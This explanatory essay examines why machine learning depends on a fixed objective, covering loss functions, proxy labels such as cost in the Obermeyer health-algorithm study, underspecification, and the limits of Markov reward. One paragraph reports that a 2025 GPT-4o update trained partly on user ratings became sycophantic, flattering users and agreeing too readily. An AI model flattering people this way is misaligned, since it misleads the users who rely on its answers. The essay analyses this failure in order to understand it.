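# Why machine learning needs an objective fixed in advance, and what changes when the objective is ill-defined

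## The claim that learning needs an objective stated in advance

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, programmers write a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that sets those numbers from data or trial and error. They do not write out the rules the program follows. The procedure needs a way to determine which settings are better. In nearly all of machine learning, it uses a single number, the objective, which it raises or lowers as far as it can.

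Zachary Lipton pointed out how demanding this requirement is in *The Hard Problems AI Can't (Yet) Touch* (KDnuggets, 2016). Most of the field's successes come from supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers, and reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward. Lipton argued that both assume somebody already knows "a single scalar quantity whose maximization equates to success", where a scalar is a single number. That quantity is the share sorted correctly when the task is sorting photographs, and winning when it is chess or Go. Lipton could find no such quantity for a doctor. It would have to set how many years of life a leg is worth, and how much revenue should count against health, since a doctor who put infinite value on life would see every patient for free. Conversation is no easier to score. A company can measure engagement, but trolling may maximise it, and it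 is not obvious whether the aim is to be kind, to be informative or to build a lasting relationship.

Lipton argued that AI had advanced quickly where the objective was undisputed and easy to quantify, but had lagged on personal assistants, conversation and medical decisions (it no longer lags on conversation). The essay adds that uncontroversial measures of success may have made that progress possible. An agreed measure guides the learner, and it also lets researchers who have never met determine which of two ideas works better.

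Others have since made that case at more length. The statistician David Donoho, in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), credits the pace of recent AI progress to shared data, shared code and open challenge problems, which make it easy for researchers to rerun and build on each other's work. Without these, Donoho argues, far fewer people could have contributed, and doubt about what any single experiment meant would have discouraged the rest. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls competition on public leaderboards the main way the field has moved forward. A benchmark here is a public test with a fixed scoring rule. As some evidence for what benchmarks get right, Hardt notes that models' ranking on ImageNet, the image-recognition test that dominated the 2010s, largely held on other datasets, even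 one that researchers made as unlike ImageNet as they could. The accuracy figures did not carry over. Hardt acknowledges that nobody predicted this success, and that it remains more an observation in hindsight than a lesson anyone can explain.

The AI researcher Jason Wei restated the claim for current AI systems in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He proposed as a "law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily someone can check a solution. The first of his five conditions for easy checking is that everyone agrees what good solutions are. As evidence, he notes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past decade met the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of those proposed. But he also observes that a benchmark without those conditions would struggle to become popular, which weakens the argument. Tasks that nobody could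 score mostly never became popular benchmarks, so the benchmark results cannot show whether those tasks were harder to learn or only harder to show progress on.

### Learning from answers and learning from reward

In supervised learning, the data include the correct answers. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook that Lipton co-wrote, gives the example of predicting whether a hospital patient will survive the next 30 days. The data for each past patient consist of a description (age, vital signs, current medications, recent procedures) and a label recording whether the patient survived. The model's parameters start at random, so its first predictions are worthless. A loss function measures how bad each prediction is, given the label. The training procedure works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss on the recorded cases, makes those changes, and repeats. The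 textbook raises the question "who is to say what constitutes an improvement?", since people could disagree about whether a given change made the model better. Its answer is that a mathematical theory of learning needs a formal measure. Once someone has picked the loss function, improvement means a lower loss, so whether a change counts as an improvement is no longer open to disagreement.

In reinforcement learning, the learner, called the agent, learns from rewards rather than from correct answers. After each action, its environment responds with a new situation and a number called the reward. The agent adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. The reward is always a single number, even when the agent's information about its situation is a long list of sensor readings. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*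 in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or recharge. The reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each step, gives one point for each can and subtracts three whenever the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. The robot has to learn by trial how much searching it can risk on a low battery, but a person has already decided that one rescue cancels out three cans, and a different penalty might make a different policy best.

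An objective is fixed "in advance" if the rule for computing the score exists before training starts and the learner cannot alter it. The scores themselves may come later. A chess program finds out whether it has won only when the game ends, but the rule that a win is worth one and a loss minus one was in place at the first move. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as outside the agent, even when it happens inside the robot's or animal's own body, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. The agent may still know exactly how it earns reward and fail to earn any, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. In supervised learning, similarly, the labels and the loss function stay fixed while the parameters change. Engineers often change an objective between training runs, but the learner cannot.

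### What people want, what trains the system, and what tests it

People use the word "goal" loosely for what they want from an AI system, the signal that trains it, and the test they apply afterwards. A hospital that trains a model to predict deaths wants good care for its patients. The training signal is the loss on recorded deaths. The test is usually the model's accuracy on a test set of past patients whose records the engineers kept out of training, because a model can memorise its training cases the way a student memorises a practice exam.

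A test set can reveal memorising but not a gap between the records and what the hospital wants, since the test patients come from the same records. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues had published the year before. Their model estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia, and it rated patients who also had asthma as safer than the others. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. So the model had learned a real pattern that would also hold for held-back patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment most urgently, asthmatics would have lost the extra care that had been keeping them alive. Lipton infers from cases like this that when people ask for an explanation of a model as well as its score, they probably want something the score doesn't measure.

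Researchers can deliberately use one measure to train an agent and another to test it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small simulated worlds for studying unsafe behaviour, in which the agent learns from a visible reward but the researchers judge it by a second function that it never observes. They can do this because they built the worlds and could write down what they wanted in them. They still had to make a choice that they admit looks odd, which was to let an agent that does nothing, and so does no harm, score below one that reaches its goal unsafely.

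Outside toy worlds, nobody has a second function that measures what the designers actually want. When OpenAI prepared an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI, user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this tendency. The user trial didn't reveal the problem because, like the added training signal, it measured whether people liked the answers.

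### Five ways an objective can be ill-defined

An objective is ill-defined when there is no agreed rule for ranking every pair of outcomes. The definition refers to pairs because giving every outcome a number also ranks every pair, allowing for ties, and the learner will act on that ranking whether or not anyone intended it. Lipton's questions about the doctor conflate several ways an objective can be ill-defined, which need different remedies.

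In the mildest case, the goal is known but unstated. Doctors may weigh a drug's side effects against its benefits consistently without being able to write down how much benefit justifies a given side effect. Machine learning has long been able to use knowledge of this kind. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that nobody can write a program from scratch that recognises the word "Alexa" in raw sound, but anyone can listen to a clip and say whether the word is there, so engineers collect those judgements and fit a model to them. A model might likewise be fitted to a doctor's choices between pairs of treatments, provided that those choices follow a reasonably steady rule.

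Quality of life is a harder case because it is difficult to measure. A doctor and patient may agree that it is their goal, and even that this year was better than last, but the hospital's database records days survived, readmissions and blood pressure. Any of these can serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what is wanted, but each will differ from quality of life in some cases. A long wait for results can have much the same effect as being unable to measure them. Wei gives the example of a novel diet, which can be proposed in a moment but takes years to test on a general population.

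A person's ranking of outcomes may also be incomplete. Suppose an amputation would probably give a patient several more years of life. She may be unable to say whether the longer life without the leg is better or worse, and this need not mean that she finds the two outcomes equally good. If she did, one extra month of life would decide the matter, but many people would still be undecided. More interviews or better instruments will not fill the gap, because there is no hidden answer to find. A designer who assigns numbers to the two outcomes has made a decision that the patient had not made.

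People may also disagree about the objective. If only patients' preferences differ, the doctor can in principle use a different objective for each patient, as Lipton allows, but this does not work when one decision binds everybody. The patient, the insurer and the next person in the queue might each have a complete and measurable ranking of how the hospital could spend its budget, and the rankings would still conflict. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, considered such conflict normal in public policy. They called such problems "wicked", and held that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity. Machine learning benchmarks can have a smaller version of this problem. Hardt notes that merging results on many tasks into one ranking raises the same problem as a voting system, for which no perfect solution exists,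 and that adding a few weak models can change which model comes first.

Finally, the goal can change over time. A patient who dreads life on dialysis may find after a year that she values that life a good deal, partly because of the treatment itself. It is then unclear whether the doctor should have served her earlier preference or her later one, but an objective fixed before training builds in one of them or some average. Lipton's interpretability paper also discusses a related but different problem, in which the world changes while the goal stays fixed. The pneumonia model would have caused such a change. The aim would still have been to keep patients alive, but the model's predictions would have become less accurate. Fresh data can correct those predictions, but fresh data on the dialysis patient's preferences can only show that they have changed, not which preference should count.

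### Goals worked out along the way

All of this treats the goal as something that is either present or missing before the work begins. An older view is that people often discover their goal by working on the problem. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, developed this view in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He listed six characteristics of a well structured problem, the first of which is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical process for applying it.

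An architect designing a house has no such criterion at the start. The client mentions a number of rooms and a budget, and the architect discovers the other requirements while designing. Thinking about the heating, for example, reminds the architect that the house should stay at 70 degrees when it is five below outside, and a scale model shows relations between the parts that the plans did not. At any given moment the architect is working on a fairly well structured piece of the problem, although the whole is ill structured. Simon notes that an architect working this way can forget and violate requirements considered earlier, and never think of others at all. The order of work also affects the result, so a designer who starts from the façade will produce a different house from one who starts from the rooms.

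Simon counted even chess as ill structured, while Lipton offered it as a model of clarity, because they were looking at different things. The test at the end of a chess game is definite, but a player in the middle of one cannot compute which move will lead to a win, and so has to use rough substitutes for that test and keep revising them. Chess is therefore a hard search with a well-defined objective, whereas the architect also lacks a definite final test.

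From these cases Simon drew an optimistic conclusion, nearly the reverse of Lipton's. He held that there is no real boundary between the two sorts of problem, and that an ordinary problem solver can handle the ill structured sort if it has a large memory that keeps supplying new requirements as the work calls them up. This is a persuasive account of how design proceeds, but it falls short as an answer to Lipton in two places. First, Simon was describing programs that search for a solution. A search can take on a new requirement halfway and carry on, whereas a learning procedure has by then already adjusted its parameters towards the old objective. Second, the requirements in the memory still have to come from somewhere, and they still conflict. Simon's own example of design in a large organisation is a British battleship, on which some fourteen departments had a say. Their demands overlapped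 and the ship could not satisfy all of them, so the officers met to agree on "the compromises which will least impair the value of the ship". Nobody had written down what that value was, but the officers could manage without a definition because they could argue until they agreed. A procedure that learns by raising a number would have needed the definition before it began.

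## How supervised learning depends on a chosen loss and label

The steps of supervised learning show where it needs an objective. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook that Hardt wrote with Benjamin Recht, gives these steps in general form.

The engineer starts with pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where each x describes a case, such as a patient, and each y is the label. Next comes a family of functions, meaning the set of rules that the procedure may choose among. In a simple family, a rule multiplies each item in the description by a weight and adds up the results, so choosing a rule means choosing the weights. The engineer also picks a loss function, and averaging the loss over the data gives the empirical risk of a rule f:

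empirical risk = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Supervised learning usually means looking for the rule in the family with the smallest average, which is called empirical risk minimisation. To find it, the procedure computes a gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. It then moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

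new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

In practice the procedure usually estimates the gradient from one or a few randomly drawn examples at a time.

If the engineer leaves out the loss, the pairs and the family of functions remain, but there is nothing to average, and so no gradient to give the update a direction. There is also no basis for preferring a rule that matches every record to one that predicts death for every patient.

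Not every method follows these steps. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an overview of the field, introduces the nearest-neighbour classifier before empirical risk minimisation. This classifier stores the examples and gives a new case the majority label among the most similar ones, without computing a loss. But taking the majority is the best policy only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missing an illness is much worse than a false alarm, one ill neighbour out of five may be reason enough to treat. The overview therefore defines the learning problem as minimising expected loss, regardless of the method used.

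### One set of data, several right answers

Suppose three patients with identical records stay in hospital for 1, 2 and 9 days. A model has to give all three the same prediction, and the best prediction depends on the loss. Squared error, the most common loss for predicting quantities, is the square of the difference between prediction and label. Predicting the mean, 4, gives the lowest possible total, 9 + 4 + 25 = 38, while predicting 2 gives 1 + 0 + 49 = 50. Absolute error is the size of the difference, and its total is lowest at the median, 2. Predicting 4 then gives 3 + 2 + 5 = 10, compared with 1 + 0 + 7 = 8 for the median.

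The two answers differ because the losses have different gradients. Under squared error, each patient's effect on the gradient is proportional to the distance between their stay and the prediction, and at 4 the two short stays (3 + 2) balance the long one (5). Under absolute error, every patient has an equal effect, so the prediction settles where as many patients lie above it as below. If the longest stay had been 90 days, the squared-error answer would have risen to 31, while the absolute-error answer would still be 2. A manager planning bed numbers needs the mean, because long stays fill beds. A nurse telling a family what to expect might prefer the median.

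Knowing the best prediction under one loss may not be enough to work out the best prediction under another. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) describes an outcome that is 0 with a probability of 40% and is otherwise spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. The best prediction is about 0.83 under absolute error and 0.54 under squared error (the paper prints 0.45, apparently by mistake), and the 0.83 cannot be worked out from the 0.54 alone.

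Even when everyone agrees on the objective, engineers often train on a different one. If the aim is to minimize wrong diagnoses, the obvious loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. But a tiny change to a parameter usually changes no diagnosis, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the update leaves the parameters unchanged. Engineers therefore use a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss, and hope that lowering it will also reduce the number of errors. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, theory sometimes justifies this hope, but in general people find out by trial and error whether the substitute works.

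### When one mistake costs more than another

The loss matters just as much in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a missed illness has a loss of 9, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and a correct decision has a loss of 0. If p is the probability that the patient is ill, treating has an expected loss of 1 − p, since the treatment is wasted if the patient is healthy, and not treating has an expected loss of 9p. Treating has the lower expected loss when 9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1. If both errors had the same loss, the threshold would be 0.5. A patient with a 20% chance of being ill would then be treated at a hospital that used the first loss but not at one that used the second, even if both hospitals had the same model and records.

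The records can show how often patients like this one turned out to be ill. More records will make the estimate of p more accurate, but they won't show how bad a missed illness is compared with a false alarm. An analyst could try to infer that ratio from doctors' past decisions. If the doctors began treating at a 10% probability of illness, they acted as if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm. Adopting their ratio would still be a choice, and a good one only if the doctors had estimated the probabilities well.

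In this example, hospitals would not have to agree on costs before training if a model gave the true probability for every patient, because each hospital could apply its own threshold. Gopalan and colleagues start from this observation but point out that learning the true probabilities is impossible in general. A learned model makes errors, and how much each error matters depends on the costs. In one of their examples, the best straight line for separating positive cases from negative ones runs in a different direction for each cost ratio, so moving the threshold of a single linear model is not enough.

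They train the model for a property called multicalibration. Of the cases that the model rates at 30%, for example, about 30% should turn out positive, both overall and within each of many subgroups. They prove that, after a simple conversion for whichever loss the user picks, such a model does almost as well as the best rule in a reference family, provided that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, as squared and absolute error are) and not too steep. A hospital could then adopt a treatment invented years later, with new risks, without retraining the model. The drawback is that multicalibration requires many training examples, according to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025).

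A designer can leave the choice of loss open within some families of losses, but not across all of them. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, study forecasters that predict cases one after another and are scored by "proper" losses, for which giving the true probability is always an optimal forecast. No forecaster can do well on all bounded proper losses at once. For any forecaster, there are arbitrarily long sequences of cases on which, under some bounded proper loss, it does worse than the better of two very simple rules by an average of at least one-twelfth of the maximum loss per case. This happens because a proper loss can jump at any threshold, so the jump can be placed to suit the outcomes. For a narrower family called mixable losses, which includes squared error, the total excess grows only about as fast as the cube root of the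 number of cases, so the average excess shrinks towards zero. All of these results assume that the outcome to be predicted has already been chosen.

### The label is part of the objective

A model that predicts the wrong thing accurately will have a low loss. The best-documented case is in Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such software is applied to roughly 200 million people a year. The software in the study used a year of insurance claims, with race left out, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year, so the label was cost, which stood in for health need.

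Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared them with the patients' actual costs and health. The software predicted cost well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But it predicted health badly. At the 97th percentile, the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers to getting care and to the way the health system treats Black patients. A more accurate model of cost would have reproduced this gap. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below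 it, the Black share of those enrolled automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. For each model, the table shows what the highest-risk 3% of patients accounted for.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
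| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what it had been trained to find, though the differences in the first two columns are modest. Changing the label had a much larger effect on the share of Black patients, which nearly doubled. Someone comparing the models only on the first two columns might have thought the choice of label unimportant. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A new label combining health with cost reduced one measure of that bias by 84%.

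Cost was a reasonable label, since the programme existed partly to save money. The number of chronic conditions is also only a proxy for health, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses on record. To guard against this, the study also compared laboratory results and blood pressure, which showed the same pattern. The health systems wanted to enrol the people who would benefit most, and they assumed that these were the people with the greatest needs. A more fundamental problem is that none of the three labels measures benefit, which would require knowing how each patient would have done both with and without the programme.

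### How data scientists settle on a label

In standard measurement theory, the analyst defines a concept, designs a measure for it and only then collects data. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, and found that they largely worked in the opposite direction, starting from existing data and adjusting the target until it seemed good enough. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand.

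Researchers can swap one prediction target for another. One researcher who wanted to predict the complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was more closely related to the available biomarkers. Some of the inputs were then nearly part of the definition of the outcome, so it was unclear whether the model had predicted anything. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, not to treat patients.

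Other participants combined several outcomes into one measure. To measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students, one participant predicted their school grades from their standardised test scores and took the difference between their actual and predicted grades. Students whose grades fell short counted as having a poor work ethic. The measure matched later drop-out and graduation fairly well, though a long illness or a part-time job could produce the same shortfall. Another participant built a combined measure of student "engagement" but didn't use it, because engineers and product managers distrusted it whenever it didn't show that their new features had helped.

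The participants were willing to compromise on whether a target measured the right thing, but several had strict cut-offs for how well a model had to predict it. One would not continue with a project that scored below 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because, unlike validity, predictive performance can be reduced to one number. If so, targets will tend to drift from what an organisation cares about towards what its data can predict. One team, though, dropped an accurate model for detecting coeliac disease when it realised that only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results, but the model was meant for everyone who came to the clinic. The study had only fifteen participants, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it cannot show how common any of this is. It does show that the objective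 may go through many versions before the final training run, as data scientists, like Simon's architect, discover what they want by working on the problem.

### Learning without labels

Unsupervised learning uses data without labels, but most methods still minimise a loss that compares the data with something else. K-means clustering, the standard method for sorting data into groups, looks for the set of centres that minimises the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. With the three hospital stays and one centre, the best position is 4 and the total is 38, as before. With two centres, the method groups 1 with 2 and leaves 9 on its own, which reduces the total to 0.5. With three, the total is zero. Because adding centres can keep lowering the loss until it reaches zero, the loss cannot determine how many groups there are, and a person has to choose. Some other clustering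 methods have no overall loss and repeatedly merge the two closest groups, but a person still has to choose how to measure the distance between groups.

A network called an autoencoder learns, without human labellers, to compress each image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. The usual loss is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. A small tumour covers few pixels, so the network can blur it out of a scan with almost no increase in the loss. Whoever chose that loss decided, perhaps without noticing, that every pixel matters equally. Language models trained on next-word prediction also learn without human labellers, but the text supplies a label, the next word.

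### Equal loss, different behaviour

Choosing a loss and a label does not determine which model training produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out test data. Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. Early on, the growth rate of infections depends only on the difference between the transmission rate and the reciprocal of the infectious period. Many pairs of values give the same difference and fit the early data equally well, but the peaks they predict can be orders of magnitude apart. Because these pairs have the same loss, the forecast depends on where the training procedure started.

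The same thing happened with large neural networks. The team trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. On ordinary test images their accuracy was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones. The team also trained language models to rate how similar two sentences are. These models were about equally accurate but differed widely in how strongly they linked professions with gender. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as safe had a different problem, because the misleading pattern was in its data and any accurate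 model would have learned it. In these experiments some of the models were fine, but the objective did not favour them over the others.

Later work on language models has been more reassuring about average performance. *PolyPythias* (2025) analysed fifty training runs of small language models and found their performance largely stable across seeds, apart from some outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, larger models came back into closer agreement, but the smallest never did. Agreement was also less reliable for rare words than for common ones. This is consistent with the 2020 results, in which the models differed most on inputs unlike most of their training data.

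The problem seems harder to avoid when the outcome is partly random. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial data, argues that when outcomes are noisy, many models can have nearly equal error, and that the optimiser, the update rule used in training, then influences which one results. Someone whose loan or bail depends on a prediction might therefore have received the opposite answer from an equally accurate model. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that estimating the extent of such disagreement takes fairly little computation. In one test, a small but varied set of models gave nearly the same estimate as a set of about two million.

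Once engineers know that many models are tied, they can choose among them by a further criterion. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes searches for the least discriminatory of the tied models, or for ways to make individual predictions less arbitrary. D'Amour and colleagues recommended testing separately for each behaviour the application requires, and their results suggested that imposing such requirements need not reduce ordinary accuracy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds a requirement into training by making every model express its output through a library of concepts that the designers choose beforehand. Different runs still end with different parameters, but their explanations all use the same concepts.

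## How reinforcement learning depends on reward, and which goals a reward can express

Reinforcement learning has no recorded answers, so the reward function serves as both the loss and the label. The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, a starting state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Similarly, a Markov reward depends only on the latest step.

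The agent tries to maximise its expected return, in which later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a can that the office robot collects now counts as 1 and a can at the next step as 0.9, and one can at every step for ever adds up to 10. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. Values obey the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

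value of a state = expected reward for the next step + γ × expected value of the state after it

Suppose the robot always finds two cans when it searches on a full battery, which leaves the battery low. On a low battery it can recharge, which takes one step and earns nothing, or search again. Four times out of five, searching again brings in two cans and leaves the battery low. Otherwise the battery runs flat, the robot loses three points, and its rescuers return it fully charged. If the robot always recharges, the equations are full = 2 + 0.9 × low and low = 0.9 × full, so a low battery is worth about 9.5. If it always searches, a low battery is worth about 11.5, so it should search. But if only the penalty changes, from three points to five, always searching makes a low battery worth only about 8.1, and the robot should recharge.

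Most real problems have too many states for anyone to solve the equations one by one. Engineers then often use a neural network as the policy and adjust its parameters by a method called the policy gradient. The agent tries actions with the probabilities that its current policy gives them, and after each action the procedure makes this update:

change in parameters = step size × return that followed the action × direction that makes the action more likely

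The probabilities of the available actions must add up to one, so actions followed by large returns tend to become more likely and the others less likely.

Without a reward function, a reinforcement learning problem still has states, actions and transitions. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, call this a controlled Markov process. The agent could learn everything about it, including how often searching on a low battery runs the battery flat. But the Bellman equation would have no rewards to add up and the policy gradient would have no return to multiply by, so there would be no basis for ranking a policy that keeps the battery charged above one that runs it flat every day.

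### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains why this matters using John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning in general would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

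Proving or refuting the hypothesis requires first deciding what a goal is. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. They consider three forms her goal could take. The first is a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable. The second is a partial ordering of policies, which might rank some as excellent, some as good and some as dreadful, and leave the rest unranked. The third is a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. With an ordering of trajectories, she could ask Bob to reach the destination safely in under thirty steps, or failing that to reach a halfway point in under twenty.

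They proved that for each of these forms there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, the state is the agent's position on a grid, and the task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever that is. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. If a reward makes all four optimal, every direction is an optimal move in every square. An agent that zigzags therefore makes an optimal move each time and earns as much as one that goes straight.

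### A task with two states and two actions

The same thing happens in a much smaller example with two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. Either action takes the agent to the other state. The task is to use a different action in each state, so the acceptable policies are "1 in left, 2 in right" and "2 in left, 1 in right".

Let L₁ and L₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the left state, and R₁ and R₂ the rewards in the right state. An agent that starts on the left alternates between the states for ever, so the value of its policy is its left reward plus γ times its right reward, all multiplied by the same constant, 1/(1 − γ²). Leaving out the constant, the values are:

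- acceptable policies: L₁ + γR₂ and L₂ + γR₁
- unacceptable policies: L₁ + γR₁ and L₂ + γR₂

The values of the two policies in each pair add up to L₁ + L₂ + γR₁ + γR₂. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, V, their sum is 2V, so the values of the two unacceptable policies also add up to 2V. Neither unacceptable policy can have a value above V, so both have a value of exactly V. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes all four optimal.

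Abel and colleagues found that the task is impossible to express whatever the transitions and the discount. For example, if the layout were changed so that action 1 kept the agent in the left state forever, the agent's choice in the right state would never matter, and "always 1" would tie with an acceptable policy.

The reason is that a Markov reward can make an action optimal in a state, but cannot make that depend on what the agent does in other states. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact test for this. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward only if there is a list of allowed actions for each state, and the set contains every policy that keeps to those lists. So no Markov reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if mixing the three is optimal, so is always playing rock.

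A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by requiring only that every acceptable policy earn more reward than every unacceptable one, even if the acceptable policies are not equally good. Suppose that three of the four policies are acceptable and only "always 2" is not. No reward makes exactly those three optimal. But if action 1 earns more than action 2 in both states, "always 1" ranks first, the two mixed policies come next, and "always 2" ranks last. Even this weaker requirement cannot be met in the original task, because the two acceptable policies together earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both earn more than each of those.

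### How often a reward exists

Abel and colleagues used random sampling to find out how common it is for a task to have no reward that expresses it. Their standard test world had four states and three actions, which allows 81 policies that pick one fixed action in each state. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from each other. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no reward. The share that could be expressed fell most noticeably as the acceptable policies became less alike, which fits the two-state example, where the acceptable policies disagree in both states. These trends may be specific to the worlds they tested. The experiment shows that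 inexpressible tasks are not rare among random sets of policies, but it can't be used to estimate how often a designer will meet one, because random sets are not a sample of what people want.

The check finds a suitable reward whenever one exists, reports when none does, and runs in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It was tested on a textbook grid with a goal square and a fire square, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire moved in a safe direction and relied on a slip to make progress. A standard learning algorithm soon found one of these policies when trained with the computed reward. When trained with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended with a policy slightly different from both, because that reward makes other behaviour optimal.

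McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of lecture slides, cites this work as evidence that finding the right reward can be "surprisingly easy" under certain circumstances. Those circumstances are demanding, because Alice has to know the transitions and be able to list the policies she would accept. She also has to know which environment Bob will work in, because Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Their procedure turns an already well-defined goal into numbers, whereas the hard part for Lipton's doctor was defining the goal.

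### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They define a history as a sequence of observations and actions that an agent might experience, and a goal as a preference between gambles over histories. A gamble might be a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, its histories always rank higher under the goal. They proved that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if the goal meets five conditions. In the table, A, B and C stand for gambles or single histories.

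| Condition | In plain words | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, one is better or they are equally good | A patient cannot rank a longer life without her leg against a shorter life with it |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A committee's majority votes run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing the same chance of C into both A and B does not change which is better | Make as many deliveries as possible, averaging at most one traffic violation a day |
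| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Put safety first, and use speed only to break ties |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Use a different action in each state |

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. In the 1940s they proved that a preference meets these conditions exactly when every outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher expected utility. These conditions are enough to define a kind of reward, since the reward for each step could be the amount that step adds to the utility of the history so far. But an agent or designer would need to remember the whole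 history to compute it.

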